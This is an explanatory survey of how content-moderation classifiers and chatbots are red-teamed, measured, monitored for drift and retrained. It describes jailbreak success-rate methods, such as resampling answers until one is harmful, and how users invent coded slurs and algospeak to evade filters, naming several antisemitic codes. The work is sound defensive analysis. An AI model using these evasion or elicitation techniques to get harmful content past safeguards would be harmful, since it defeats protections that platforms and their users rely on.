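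They propose using these records to set limits instead. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and later removes another 140,000 because users correctly reported them. Those 140,000 are definite misses, so even if all million original removals were correct, recall could be no higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This limit holds even though people who report posts are not typical users, because any violations they failed to report would only lower recall further.

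Successful appeals set a minimum for wrongful removals in the same way. If the platform reverses 47,000 of the million removals, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standard. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes.

These figures are invented, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on real data. The recall limit will be too low unless it uses a full count of correct removals, including those made by other systems under the same rule. Few appeals or reports may also mean only that few people bothered to send them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore insist that platforms describe a rule or language with no such findings as unexamined rather than clean.

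### When a test finds no failures

If a classifier's failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A classifier that makes no mistakes in 300 trials could still fail about 1% of the time. If it makes no mistakes in a grid cell with only 20 cases, its failure rate there could still be 14%.

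A 1% false positive rate can be far too high for a content classifier. If 0.5% of posts violate policy, 90% precision requires a false positive rate of about 0.05%, and confirming that rate would take about 6,000 random permitted posts with no false flags. Testing for misses requires random violating posts, and reviewers would have to label about 60,000 posts to find 300.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides about harms of different rarity. The calculations use 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for chatbots.

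| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | Trials needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

Kaur argues that such tests still have some value. A clean result on 520 trials is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence that a developer has halved a common harm. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2,000 as if it is 1 in 1,000, so it barely helps distinguish between those rates.

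These calculations also require independent trials. If 300 cases come from 12 templates with 25 cases each, and results within a template have a correlation of just 0.1, they carry about as much information as 88 independent cases. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean result is then over 3% rather than 1%. An expert who tries 100 attacks, adjusting each one based on the last result, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the attacks depend on one another.

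One skilled campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose an attack team breaks 90% of weak classifiers and 10% of strong ones. If the team fails to break a classifier, the odds that the classifier is strong increase ninefold. But if the team also breaks 85% of strong classifiers, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a team can tell strong classifiers from weak ones. Kaur recommends measuring this ability by having the team attack systems with known weaknesses.

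Finally, even if a test finds no failures, the failure rate on other kinds of input could still be high. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers write.

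### Forecasting rare failures

A service that handles billions of inputs will encounter failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures from inputs that nearly caused a failure.

A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given harmful output. A query with a probability of 0.1% will usually look safe when a tester tries it once. The method has four steps:

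1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could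 give the same information in many other words.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that forecasts were much worse on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One cause of such errors is a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. The scores of the ordinary prompts may not show that these dangerous prompts exist.

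Neither study tested content classifiers, but adapting the method would be fairly simple because a classifier already produces a continuous score. A team could score 5,000 permitted posts and use the ten highest scores to forecast the highest score among a million such posts and whether it would cross the threshold. The method would work less well for coded language, because a classifier that doesn't recognize a code may give the post a very low score, and the test would then show no near misses.

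### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a system to fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same thing.

Many published comparisons fail on the first point. One study of a Llama 2 chat model reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. For its own attack, the study generated 392 answers to each harmful request, selected the one that looked most harmful, and counted a success if that answer was judged harmful. The rival attack got one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers.

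Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer. They sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to a smaller Llama 2 model and generated 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best method on the same model, though it used a different judge.

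A content classifier usually gives the same post the same score each time, but an attacker can reword the post. If each new wording has a 10% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others, at least one of ten wordings will get past it 65% of the time. One team could report a 10% success rate and another 65% for the same classifier, if the first counted individual wordings and the second counted messages, each tried in ten wordings.

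Rates can also differ because of mistakes in judging success. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share w of failed attacks as successes, then

reported rate = tα + w(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The table shows the error rates that their example implies.

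| | True success rate | Real successes recognised | Failed attacks counted as successes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks clearly worse only because the judge is more prone to label its answers harmful. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

This problem is smaller for content classifiers if they all receive the same posts, because the correct label depends on the post, not on the classifier's output. But if testers attack each classifier separately, the posts differ, and the share of wrong labels may differ too. A shared set of posts also has to exclude attacks written to fool only one classifier.

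The attempts must actually test the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the comparison of attack methods had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. One clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted. Answering the two permitted requests would not have broken the policy, but each answer would have raised a chatbot's attack success rate.

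## How users change their language in response

Tests for coded language go out of date because users react to moderation. Once engineers train a classifier to catch a term, people who notice their posts disappearing switch to another. The test set still contains the old term, so the classifier keeps passing the test while posts with the new term get through.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of hateful posts that use the codes in its test set and 30% of those that use newer codes. If 80% of coded hateful posts use the tested codes, the classifier catches 82% of all coded hateful posts. If users switch to newer codes and that share falls to 20%, it catches 43%, but its test score stays at 95%.

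The Forward's *Online Racists Come Up With New Offensive Codewords* reports that racists who had been marking out Jews with triple parentheses began calling them "Skypes" in response to a project by Google's Jigsaw to remove bigoted language with AI. The new word is harder to block than an unusual symbol, because blocking it would also remove ordinary posts about the video-calling service. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same pattern in videos that promote eating disorders. When platforms ban respelled terms, users invent more or take over innocent hashtags, which platforms can't ban without affecting everyone else who uses them.

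An ordinary word that gains a hateful meaning usually keeps its old one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) searched more than 20,000 entries from existing word lists for English words with this history and kept 19, including "snowflake". Only 44 of the 117 senses they list for these words are derogatory.

### How much accuracy falls

Researchers measure the effect of time by training a model on older posts and testing it on newer ones. They compare the result with the result from a random split, in which the training and test posts come from the same period. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on five datasets in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*.

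| Dataset | Period covered | F1 points lost when the test posts were newer |
|---|---|---|
| English, racism and sexism | 33 months | 16.9 |
| Italian, hate against immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 9.7 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.8 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.5 |

Time alone doesn't explain these differences, since the Chinese dataset covers the longest period and shows almost no loss. In the dataset with the largest loss, Wiegand and colleagues found that a few accounts had written most of the abuse. Splitting that dataset by date can also split it by author, so some of the 16.9-point loss may have nothing to do with changing language. A general-purpose model that Jin and colleagues had not trained on the dataset scored 7 points higher on the newer tweets than on the random test set, so the newer tweets were not inherently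 harder.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, tracked the decline month by month. They used 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, and the moderators' decision on each. They trained one model only on comments sent before the eight-month test period, and another on the same number of comments spread over the whole 20 months.

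| Month of test comments | F1, older comments only | F1, comments from the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| January 2020 | 64.1 | 65.1 |
| March 2020 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| June 2020 | 47.3 | 57.2 |

The first model lost 18 points in eight months, but the second also lost 12, so the later comments were probably harder for other reasons too. The gap between the models, which grew from about 4 points to 10, is better evidence of how much old training data hurts performance. The real effect may be larger, because only a third of the second model's training comments came from the test period.

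Much of this loss came from the news. The word "corona" appeared about 3,000 times in the comments from March and April 2020, and the first model's training data contained no pandemic vocabulary. Readers weren't using those words to avoid moderation, but a classifier loses accuracy either way. In a separate test, models did much worse on comments newer than their training data, by up to 31 points, but lost little or nothing on older ones. The researchers suggest this is because news coverage builds on earlier stories and keeps their vocabulary.

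Justen and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had measured this kind of loss in detecting abusive language, which Florio and colleagues conducted on Italian tweets. Two models in that study, trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017, lost 23 and 28 points of F1 between September 2018 and February 2019.

Large language models also appear to do worse on newer posts. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 76 to 60. Most of that drop came from hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample, which lowers F1 even when a model's error rates stay the same. The scores of one small model that never labelled a post hateful imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the 2017 sample to about 30% of the 2022 sample. GPT-4o's own scores imply that it caught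 about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. Tracking a classifier over time therefore requires reporting both error rates as well as F1.

The same study tested whether ordinary benchmarks can identify the models that handle changing language best. Model rankings on four fixed benchmarks correlated with rankings on two tests of language change at between −0.31 and 0.19. All the margins of error included zero, so the sample of 20 models was too small to show that the rankings conflict. But the results give a buyer no reason to expect the top model on a fixed benchmark to handle new language best.

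### New terms and newer models

Newer models recognize more recent slang. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning, such as "Android" for a person of low status. It tests moderation services and language models on 490 sentences that use new terms in a toxic way and 134 that use them harmlessly.

| System | Toxic sentences caught |
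|---|---|
| Five moderation services | 0% to 26% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 62% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with further training and web search | 93% |

Baidu's service, which caught nothing in the first test, also missed all the toxic sentences in a second test without new terms, so we can learn little about slang from its score. Three of the other four services did much better on the second test.

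The small model with web search looks up a term it doesn't recognise before deciding. It wrongly flagged only about two of the 134 harmless sentences, and it did as well on terms the original model hadn't known as on those it had. This approach could save a platform from retraining its classifier for every new word. However, the test favours this approach because Cui and colleagues included a term only if Google results already showed its toxic meaning, which leaves out codes too new for anyone to have explained online. They had also trained the model on sentences from the same list of terms, so search doesn't account for the whole improvement.

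Platforms can also watch for change automatically with a drift monitor, which compares recent posts with older ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and ran several monitors on comments from 2017. The monitor for overall wording reached 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30. Meanwhile, the share of comments that attacked an identity group rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 points.

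The alarm level was probably too high, since the same monitor reached only 0.28 when Xin and colleagues compared ordinary comments with DynaHate, a dataset written to fool a classifier. But a lower alarm level might mostly pick up changes in the news, because a few new codes hardly change a platform's overall vocabulary. The monitor of missed comments is more useful, but it needs correct labels, so a platform that uses it has to keep labelling fresh random samples of its traffic.

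### How much disguise readers can follow

Users can't disguise their language without limit, because their readers also have to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, model this trade-off with two falling S-shaped curves, one for readers and one for the classifier. If d is the amount of disguise, the share of readers who understand a message is roughly

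U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the amount of disguise at which half of the readers lose the meaning, and α sets how suddenly they lose it. The chance of detection, D(d), follows a curve of the same shape with its own values. Someone trying to spread a banned message would choose the d that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

which is the chance that a reader understands the message and the classifier misses it.

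To estimate the curves, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and confirmed that GPT-4o recognised them as false. GPT-4o then picked the six words in each sentence that most influenced its decision. A researcher disguised these one at a time, from the most influential down, to make five levels of disguise that altered roughly 10% to 50% of the sentence. Doing this with seven strategies, such as respelling, emoji and code words, produced 700 items.

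Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did two tasks with each item. In the detection task, they judged whether the item contained misinformation. In the comprehension task, they tried to recover the original words, and an answer counted only if it was at least 95% similar to them.

More disguise generally lowered both detection and comprehension. Detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and comprehension in 33. With GPT-4o-mini, about 2.7 code words were enough for half of the statements to pass as acceptable. The paper's appendix gives 3.7, but 2.7 fits better with the finding that 80% of statements passed with four code words. Comprehension fell below half at 0.85 code words, so one code word was usually enough to obscure the meaning. All seven models lost the meaning of code words before they stopped detecting the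 misinformation.

Familiar respellings had little effect on either task. GPT-4o-mini still recovered most of the words at the highest level of disguise and flagged more than 80% of the statements.

These results suggest that code words are a poor way to reach strangers. Based on the two curves for GPT-4o-mini, a statement with one code word has only about a 2% chance of both being understood by readers and escaping detection, and adding more code words lowers that chance. But β depends on what readers already know. If they knew the code well enough that half could still follow a message with four code words, a statement with three would have about a 60% chance. The limit on useful disguise therefore mainly protects people outside the group, and it changes as they learn the terms.

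The experiment is only weak evidence of where the limit lies for people. It used language models in place of human readers and required them to recover nearly the exact word, while a person can often get the point of a sentence without doing so. The models also read each sentence alone, without the video, earlier posts or explanations that help people learn a code.

The models may also have recognised well-known COVID-19 claims from their training data, which would make detection easier than with a new insult. Replacing a key word can also turn a false medical claim into nonsense, and a model that doesn't label nonsense as misinformation isn't clearly wrong. Fillies and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that experiments with people are still needed. One could give the same posts to a platform's regular users and to newcomers, to measure how far shared knowledge moves the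 curve.

### From fringe forums to mainstream feeds

Some terms become familiar to outsiders without losing their hateful meaning. In *Lexical laundering*, Benzoni (2026) traces this process for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism. The dataset contains about 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms and forums, collected between September 2025 and March 2026. ISD used about 1,000 keywords to find candidate posts and a language model to remove irrelevant ones.

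The article uses four examples to show how far a term can travel:

- **Confined to the fringe:** Nearly three-quarters of the uses of a group of compound slurs were on 4chan. They are so openly offensive that nobody could pass them off as harmless slang.
- **Waiting for an event:** "Gorillion", a made-up number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, appeared at a steady rate on forums for years. Its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, when the war in Gaza began.
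- **Two meanings at once:** "Goyslop" comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites feed unhealthy food to everyone else. It was almost entirely a forum word until the end of 2023 and spread across large platforms in late 2025. One wellness creator used it in 37 videos in six months.
- **Fully mainstream:** The ending "-maxxing" came from Incel forums and now means improving almost anything. Extremists have begun adding it to antisemitic words.

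Many people who say "goyslop" just mean junk food and don't know where the word came from. The Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, emphasizes this change more than ISD does, noting that mainstream users often adopt such terms with different meanings. The two accounts are compatible, because a term can keep its old meaning for one audience and have a new one for another. Neither establishes how common each meaning is. ISD's dataset contains only posts that its model classified as antisemitic, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all uses are innocent.

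When a coded term spreads into mainstream use, the labels on old test cases can become wrong. A short post containing "goyslop" might have been clearly antisemitic when only forum users knew the term, but a similar post could now come from someone complaining about bad food. Testers therefore have to recheck the labels and add permitted cases that reflect the mainstream use.

Benzoni argues that blocklists can't keep up with new terms and that filters based on meaning also fail, because the terms appear among ordinary talk about food and entertainment. Benzoni doesn't test any filters, though, and results from Cui and colleagues suggest that current language models can recognise many such terms once their meanings are public. Benzoni's more practical suggestion is to watch for forum words that suddenly become common on large platforms. Testers could add those words to the test set before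 most users learn them.

### Fixed and growing sets of attacks

A red team can expect to finish a fixed list of weaknesses but not one that keeps growing. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves this under three assumptions: every unresolved attack has a minimum chance ε of being discovered in each round of testing, engineers fix each discovered attack before the next round, and later updates never undo a fix.

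A single attack then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

chance that any attack remains after t rounds ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, it takes about 985 rounds to lower this limit to 5%. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds, but halving the chance of discovery doubles the number of rounds needed. The time required therefore depends much more on the attacks that testers are least likely to find than on how many attacks there are.

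If new attacks keep arriving, the team will still fix each one eventually, provided the attack's chance of discovery never falls below some minimum. But there may never be a time when every attack is fixed. Suppose one new attack arrives per round and each open attack has a 1% chance of being discovered in each round. An attack stays open for 100 rounds on average, so the backlog settles at about 100. After 985 rounds, the team will probably have fixed all the original attacks, but about 100 newer ones will be open. Regular testing controls the size of the backlog, and a platform could track how long new codes go undetected instead of waiting for the backlog to be empty.

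The paper models AI security in general, and coded language may be harder to control than that model predicts. In the model, new attacks appear as the system's capabilities expand, whereas users invent new codes because the old ones stopped working. If every fix led to one new code, the number of undetected codes would never fall, however quickly the team worked. The fixes would still inconvenience users, because their readers would have to learn each new code.

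Fixing whole families of attacks helps much more than fixing attacks one at a time. Majumdar and Chavan compare the two when each round tests one attack at random. With 1,000 attacks in 50 families of 20, fixing them individually would take about 7,500 rounds on average, while fixing them by family would take about 225. A classifier that learns to undo a type of respelling might gain in this way, but learning the hidden meaning of one ordinary word gives it little help with the next.

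The paper also asks when an attacker would stop trying. It models a Stackelberg game, in which the defender chooses how much to invest and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ vr / c

where v is the value of a working attack per unit of time, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds one, and c is the cost of that effort. A new code word costs almost nothing to invent, so c is small and deterrence is difficult. The main cost is in teaching the word to readers, which the model doesn't include.

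### People who break no rule

Many people use coded language because they think a platform punishes certain words, often without knowing whether it does. They aren't trying to get a violation past a classifier. In *We are going to kill "unalive"* (2026), the writer Anil Dash describes people replacing "kill" with "unalive" and using a grape emoji for "rape" when discussing a criminal case. He points out that users may be acting on a belief nobody wants to test, and that the habit has spread into everyday speech.

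Platforms make it hard to find out which words are safe. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that TikTok users often talk about "the algorithm" as one thing that both removes videos and decides how many people see them. Someone whose video gets few views could blame a word in it, although the video might just have been unpopular. If their next video leaves out the word and does better, the word will seem to have been the cause.

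People who earn money from their posts can lose a lot if they guess wrong about which words are banned. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who develop their own theories about shadowbanning, where a platform hides someone's posts without telling them, and use algospeak to avoid it. For them, using an unnecessary code word is safer than using a word that might be banned.

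Stricter filters could therefore lead people who break no rules to use more coded language. These sources explain why that would happen, but none measures it. A platform could measure it by comparing how often people use a code for a permitted subject before and after a filter change, ideally alongside a comparison group whose filter stayed the same.

A coded term becomes harder to moderate when people also use it in permitted posts. Suppose 100 violating posts and 100 permitted ones contain the term. A filter that flags every use has a precision of 50%. If another 800 permitted posts contain it, precision falls to 10%, and each wrong removal gives people another reason to avoid plain words. Coded terms also get past the filters that readers set up for themselves. Dash notes that someone who has chosen to hide posts about sexual assault will still see those that use an emoji in place of the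 term.

A test set can show whether people have good reason to use coded language. The tester writes permitted posts on subjects such as suicide, sexual violence and war, once in plain words and once in the codes that users prefer. If the classifier flags the plain version and passes the coded one, users are right that plain words get flagged, and these false positives encourage them to write in code. If it passes both, the classifier isn't the reason to use code, though another part of the platform, such as the recommendation system, might still be penalising the plain words.

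## Retraining on the failures found

Engineers can retrain a classifier on the failures that testers find, but just adding the failed posts to the training data often works less well than hoped. The classifier may memorise those posts without learning the rule, or learn a new shortcut from them and misclassify posts it used to handle correctly. Engineers therefore spend most of their effort preparing the new examples and checking the new version before release.

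### Choosing what to fix

The first step is to reproduce the failure by sending the same text to the version now in use, and to check that the label is right. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that automates repairs to small language models. The system groups failures from the logs, marks each group as fixable or as having an external cause, and then probes the live model to confirm that the weakness is systematic.

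Retraining is the right remedy for only some real failures. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest classifier for low-quality posts rather than rule violations. They sort its misses into badly calibrated scores, errors of perception and ambiguous policy. Retraining mainly helps with errors of perception, since a new threshold may fix badly calibrated scores and a clearer rule may fix ambiguous policy.

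Next, the team groups failures that share a cause. If a classifier flags "I hate black cats", testers can change the colour and then the animal to see which word matters. For larger collections, software can propose posts that seem related while a person confirms or rejects them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried this on comments labelled for toxicity. A few hundred confirmations were enough to pick out comments about women or Christians accurately. Comments that readers had marked "sad" were much harder to pick out, even with almost 1,000. Failures tied to particular words will probably be easier to group this way than failures involving irony.

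The team can then rank the groups by harm and frequency:

priority = mistakes per day × harm per mistake

If a missed threat is 100 times as harmful as a wrongly held joke, missing 30 threats a day does more harm (30 × 100 = 3,000) than wrongly holding 2,000 jokes a day (2,000 × 1 = 2,000). People have to choose these harm weights, and the frequencies have to come from live traffic rather than the red-team report.

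Roblox, a gaming platform, uses a classifier to detect personal information in chat, such as phone numbers. To find real attempts at evasion, it samples messages from users whom the classifier has blocked in one conversation but not in the next, because some of them have found a wording that gets through (Roblox, 2025).

### Writing the new examples

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how red-teaming can feed into training. OpenAI staff attacked each new version of an early moderation model before its release. They found that text containing "#" got high hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" also raised scores for hate and violence, even in sentences about cats.

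To fix such problems, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled the blank with the name of a group to make hateful examples, and with an object such as "black blanket" to make permitted contrast cases. As a result, neither the insult nor the word "black" predicted the label on its own.

The table shows average precision on OpenAI's live traffic as the team added data.

| Training data | Hate | Most graphic violence |
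|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.165 |
| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled live examples | 0.843 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped with hate, which the templates targeted, but the score for graphic violence fell. Live examples improved both scores much more. Quality also mattered more than quantity, since performance got worse when the team added a lot of machine-written text and assumed that each piece was as harmful or harmless as the prompt had requested.

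Some violations are rare in live data. Hateful threats appeared in only 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled. The team therefore labelled a mix of random examples, examples the classifier scored highly, and examples it scored near 0.5. In a test, this mix yielded 22 times as many hateful threats per labelled example as random sampling did.

Markov and colleagues acknowledged that attacking every version by hand did not scale. Roblox has since automated part of the process. Its moderators invent ways to share personal information, language models produce variations, and engineers add whatever the classifier misses to the training data. Most real attempts involve usernames on popular social networks, so the engineers also generate conversations about rarer kinds of information, such as email addresses.

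### Training on a test suite

OpenAI's team also found that their model sometimes treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples taken from *HateCheck*, a test suite, and 17 of those were hateful. The model had learned an accidental pattern in the suite's wording.

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained models on one of two collections of tweets and then on part of *HateCheck*, holding back some of its cases for testing. In different runs, they held back the cases for one of the 29 abilities it tests, one of the seven target groups, or one of the 11 broader classes of abilities. The negation class, for example, contains both hateful and permitted negated statements.

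| What they tested | Change after training on *HateCheck* | p-value for the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities held back | Better | Both below 0.001 |
| Groups held back | Better | Both below 0.001 |
| Classes held back | Slightly worse | 0.723 and 0.174 |
| Ordinary tweets | Worse | Both below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had made no real difference. The decrease on held-back classes reported in the paper's abstract could easily be due to chance, so the evidence shows no benefit there but does not establish harm. The damage on ordinary tweets is clearer, because the two models had macro-F1 scores of 69.7 and 71.7 on their own collections before the extra training, and both scores fell significantly.

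The improvement on held-back groups is less impressive than it sounds, because *HateCheck* repeats the same templates for every group.

Engineers who train a classifier on disguised hate should include harmless posts with the same disguise. *HateCheck* includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, but no permitted ones. After training on it, a model's estimate of the probability that a harmless tweet was not hateful fell from 98% to 1%. The tweet asked for a scholarship and also had spaces between the letters.

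### Mixing in ordinary data

*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) tested whether ordinary training examples could prevent the damage. It used three language tasks other than moderation, so the results may not carry over exactly. The table shows scores on ordinary data with standard training methods.

| Training | Sentiment | Matching questions | Reading comprehension |
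|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| Ordinary data, then tests only | 82.3 | 89.4 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary data and tests mixed | 91.3 | 91.9 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary data, then the mixture | 90.8 | 91.8 | 83.4 |

Mixing prevented almost all of the loss. Reading comprehension collapsed because some tests check only that a typo doesn't change the model's answer. Some models trained on the tests alone learned to give a useless answer that the typo doesn't affect, such as the first word of the passage. Training a moderation classifier only to give counterfactual pairs equal scores carries the same risk, because the classifier can succeed by giving every post the same score.

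Across the eight training methods in the study, starting with ordinary data was safer than mixing it with the tests from the start, although mixing looked slightly better under standard training. Starting with ordinary data gave an average score of 88.0 on ordinary data, compared with 76.3 for mixing from the start and 67.5 for training on the tests alone at the end. Some methods used too little ordinary data when it was mixed in from the start.

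Gao and colleagues at Pinterest found a similar danger when they simulated retraining on the company's past traffic with differently chosen training examples. They measured what share of low-quality posts the classifier would miss if it passed the lowest-scoring half of all posts without review. In one month's test, it missed 16% after training on randomly chosen past examples and 72% after training only on the model's past errors. Passing a random half would miss about 50%, so the second model's ranking was worse than random. One likely reason is that the correct label for every past error is the opposite of the model's answer, so the model can fit those examples by reversing its answers.

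Retraining on a controlled mixture of representative, uncertain and recent posts worked better than retraining on random examples. Software rejected any batch whose share of low-quality posts or range of scores differed too much from live traffic. Over six months of simulated updates, the average miss rate was 13.3% with the mixture, 17.7% with random examples and 21.7% with no retraining.

Xin and colleagues had success with a mixture of mostly difficult posts. They aimed for 35% violating posts that the model was likely to miss, 25% likely misses involving identity groups, 25% permitted posts it was likely to flag, and 15% uncertain posts. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on newer Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. They had correct labels for all the posts they chose from. Pinterest's reviewers, by contrast, see most of the posts that the classifier escalates but only a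 sample of those it passes. Xin and colleagues also updated only a small part of the model, which may have limited the damage. A team with incomplete labels should start with random examples and add difficult ones gradually.

### Reading an improved score

A higher score on the failures can mean that the classifier has memorised those posts or learned the test's style, or that engineers have fixed the whole type of failure. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags people who quote hate speech to condemn it. This table gives invented scores for each outcome. The first four columns show the percentage correct, and the last shows F1.

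| Outcome | Posts used in training | New posts from the same templates | New posts by other writers | Failure types kept out of training | Ordinary traffic (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Posts memorised | 100 | 32 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Test learned | 100 | 95 | 35 | 55 | 64 |
| Type fixed | 96 | 92 | 88 | 61 | 70 |

Testing a retrained classifier on new posts from the same templates can't show whether it has learned the rule or only how to pass the test. The team needs to test it on posts written by people who haven't seen the training examples. A fix doesn't have to reduce other types of failure, but it shouldn't make them worse.

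Luz de Araujo and Roth's 2023 results show how misleading a single score can be. They published each test score as a combined figure with performance on ordinary data. Working backwards from those figures gives these approximate pass rates for models trained on the mixture from the start:

| Task | Before training on tests | New cases of abilities in training | Abilities held back | Classes held back |
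|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61% | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Matching questions | 63% | 96% | 68% | 60% |
| Reading comprehension | 56% | 98% | 54% | 52% |

All three models looked almost perfect on the abilities used in training. The sentiment model also improved on abilities and classes it had never seen, while the reading model got slightly worse on both. Performance on ordinary data barely changed for any of the three, so testing on that data alone would not have revealed the difference. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on tests of this kind with current methods. A team that does so anyway should keep entire types of failure out of the training data and use them for testing.

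### Regression suites and private test sets

After fixing a failure, engineers add new cases of it to a regression suite, which they rerun after every change. Those cases have to stay out of the training data, or a pass may show only that the classifier has memorised them.

Rerunning old cases matters because a better model can still break things that used to work. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, call a case that changes from right to wrong a negative flip:

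negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

Retraining a language model with a different random seed changes only the random choices made during training. In one study, this moved accuracy on four tasks by less than one point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of the cases flipped from right to wrong. On one task, moving to a larger model raised accuracy by 0.35 points even though 2.8% of cases flipped from right to wrong, so about 3.2% must have flipped from wrong to right.

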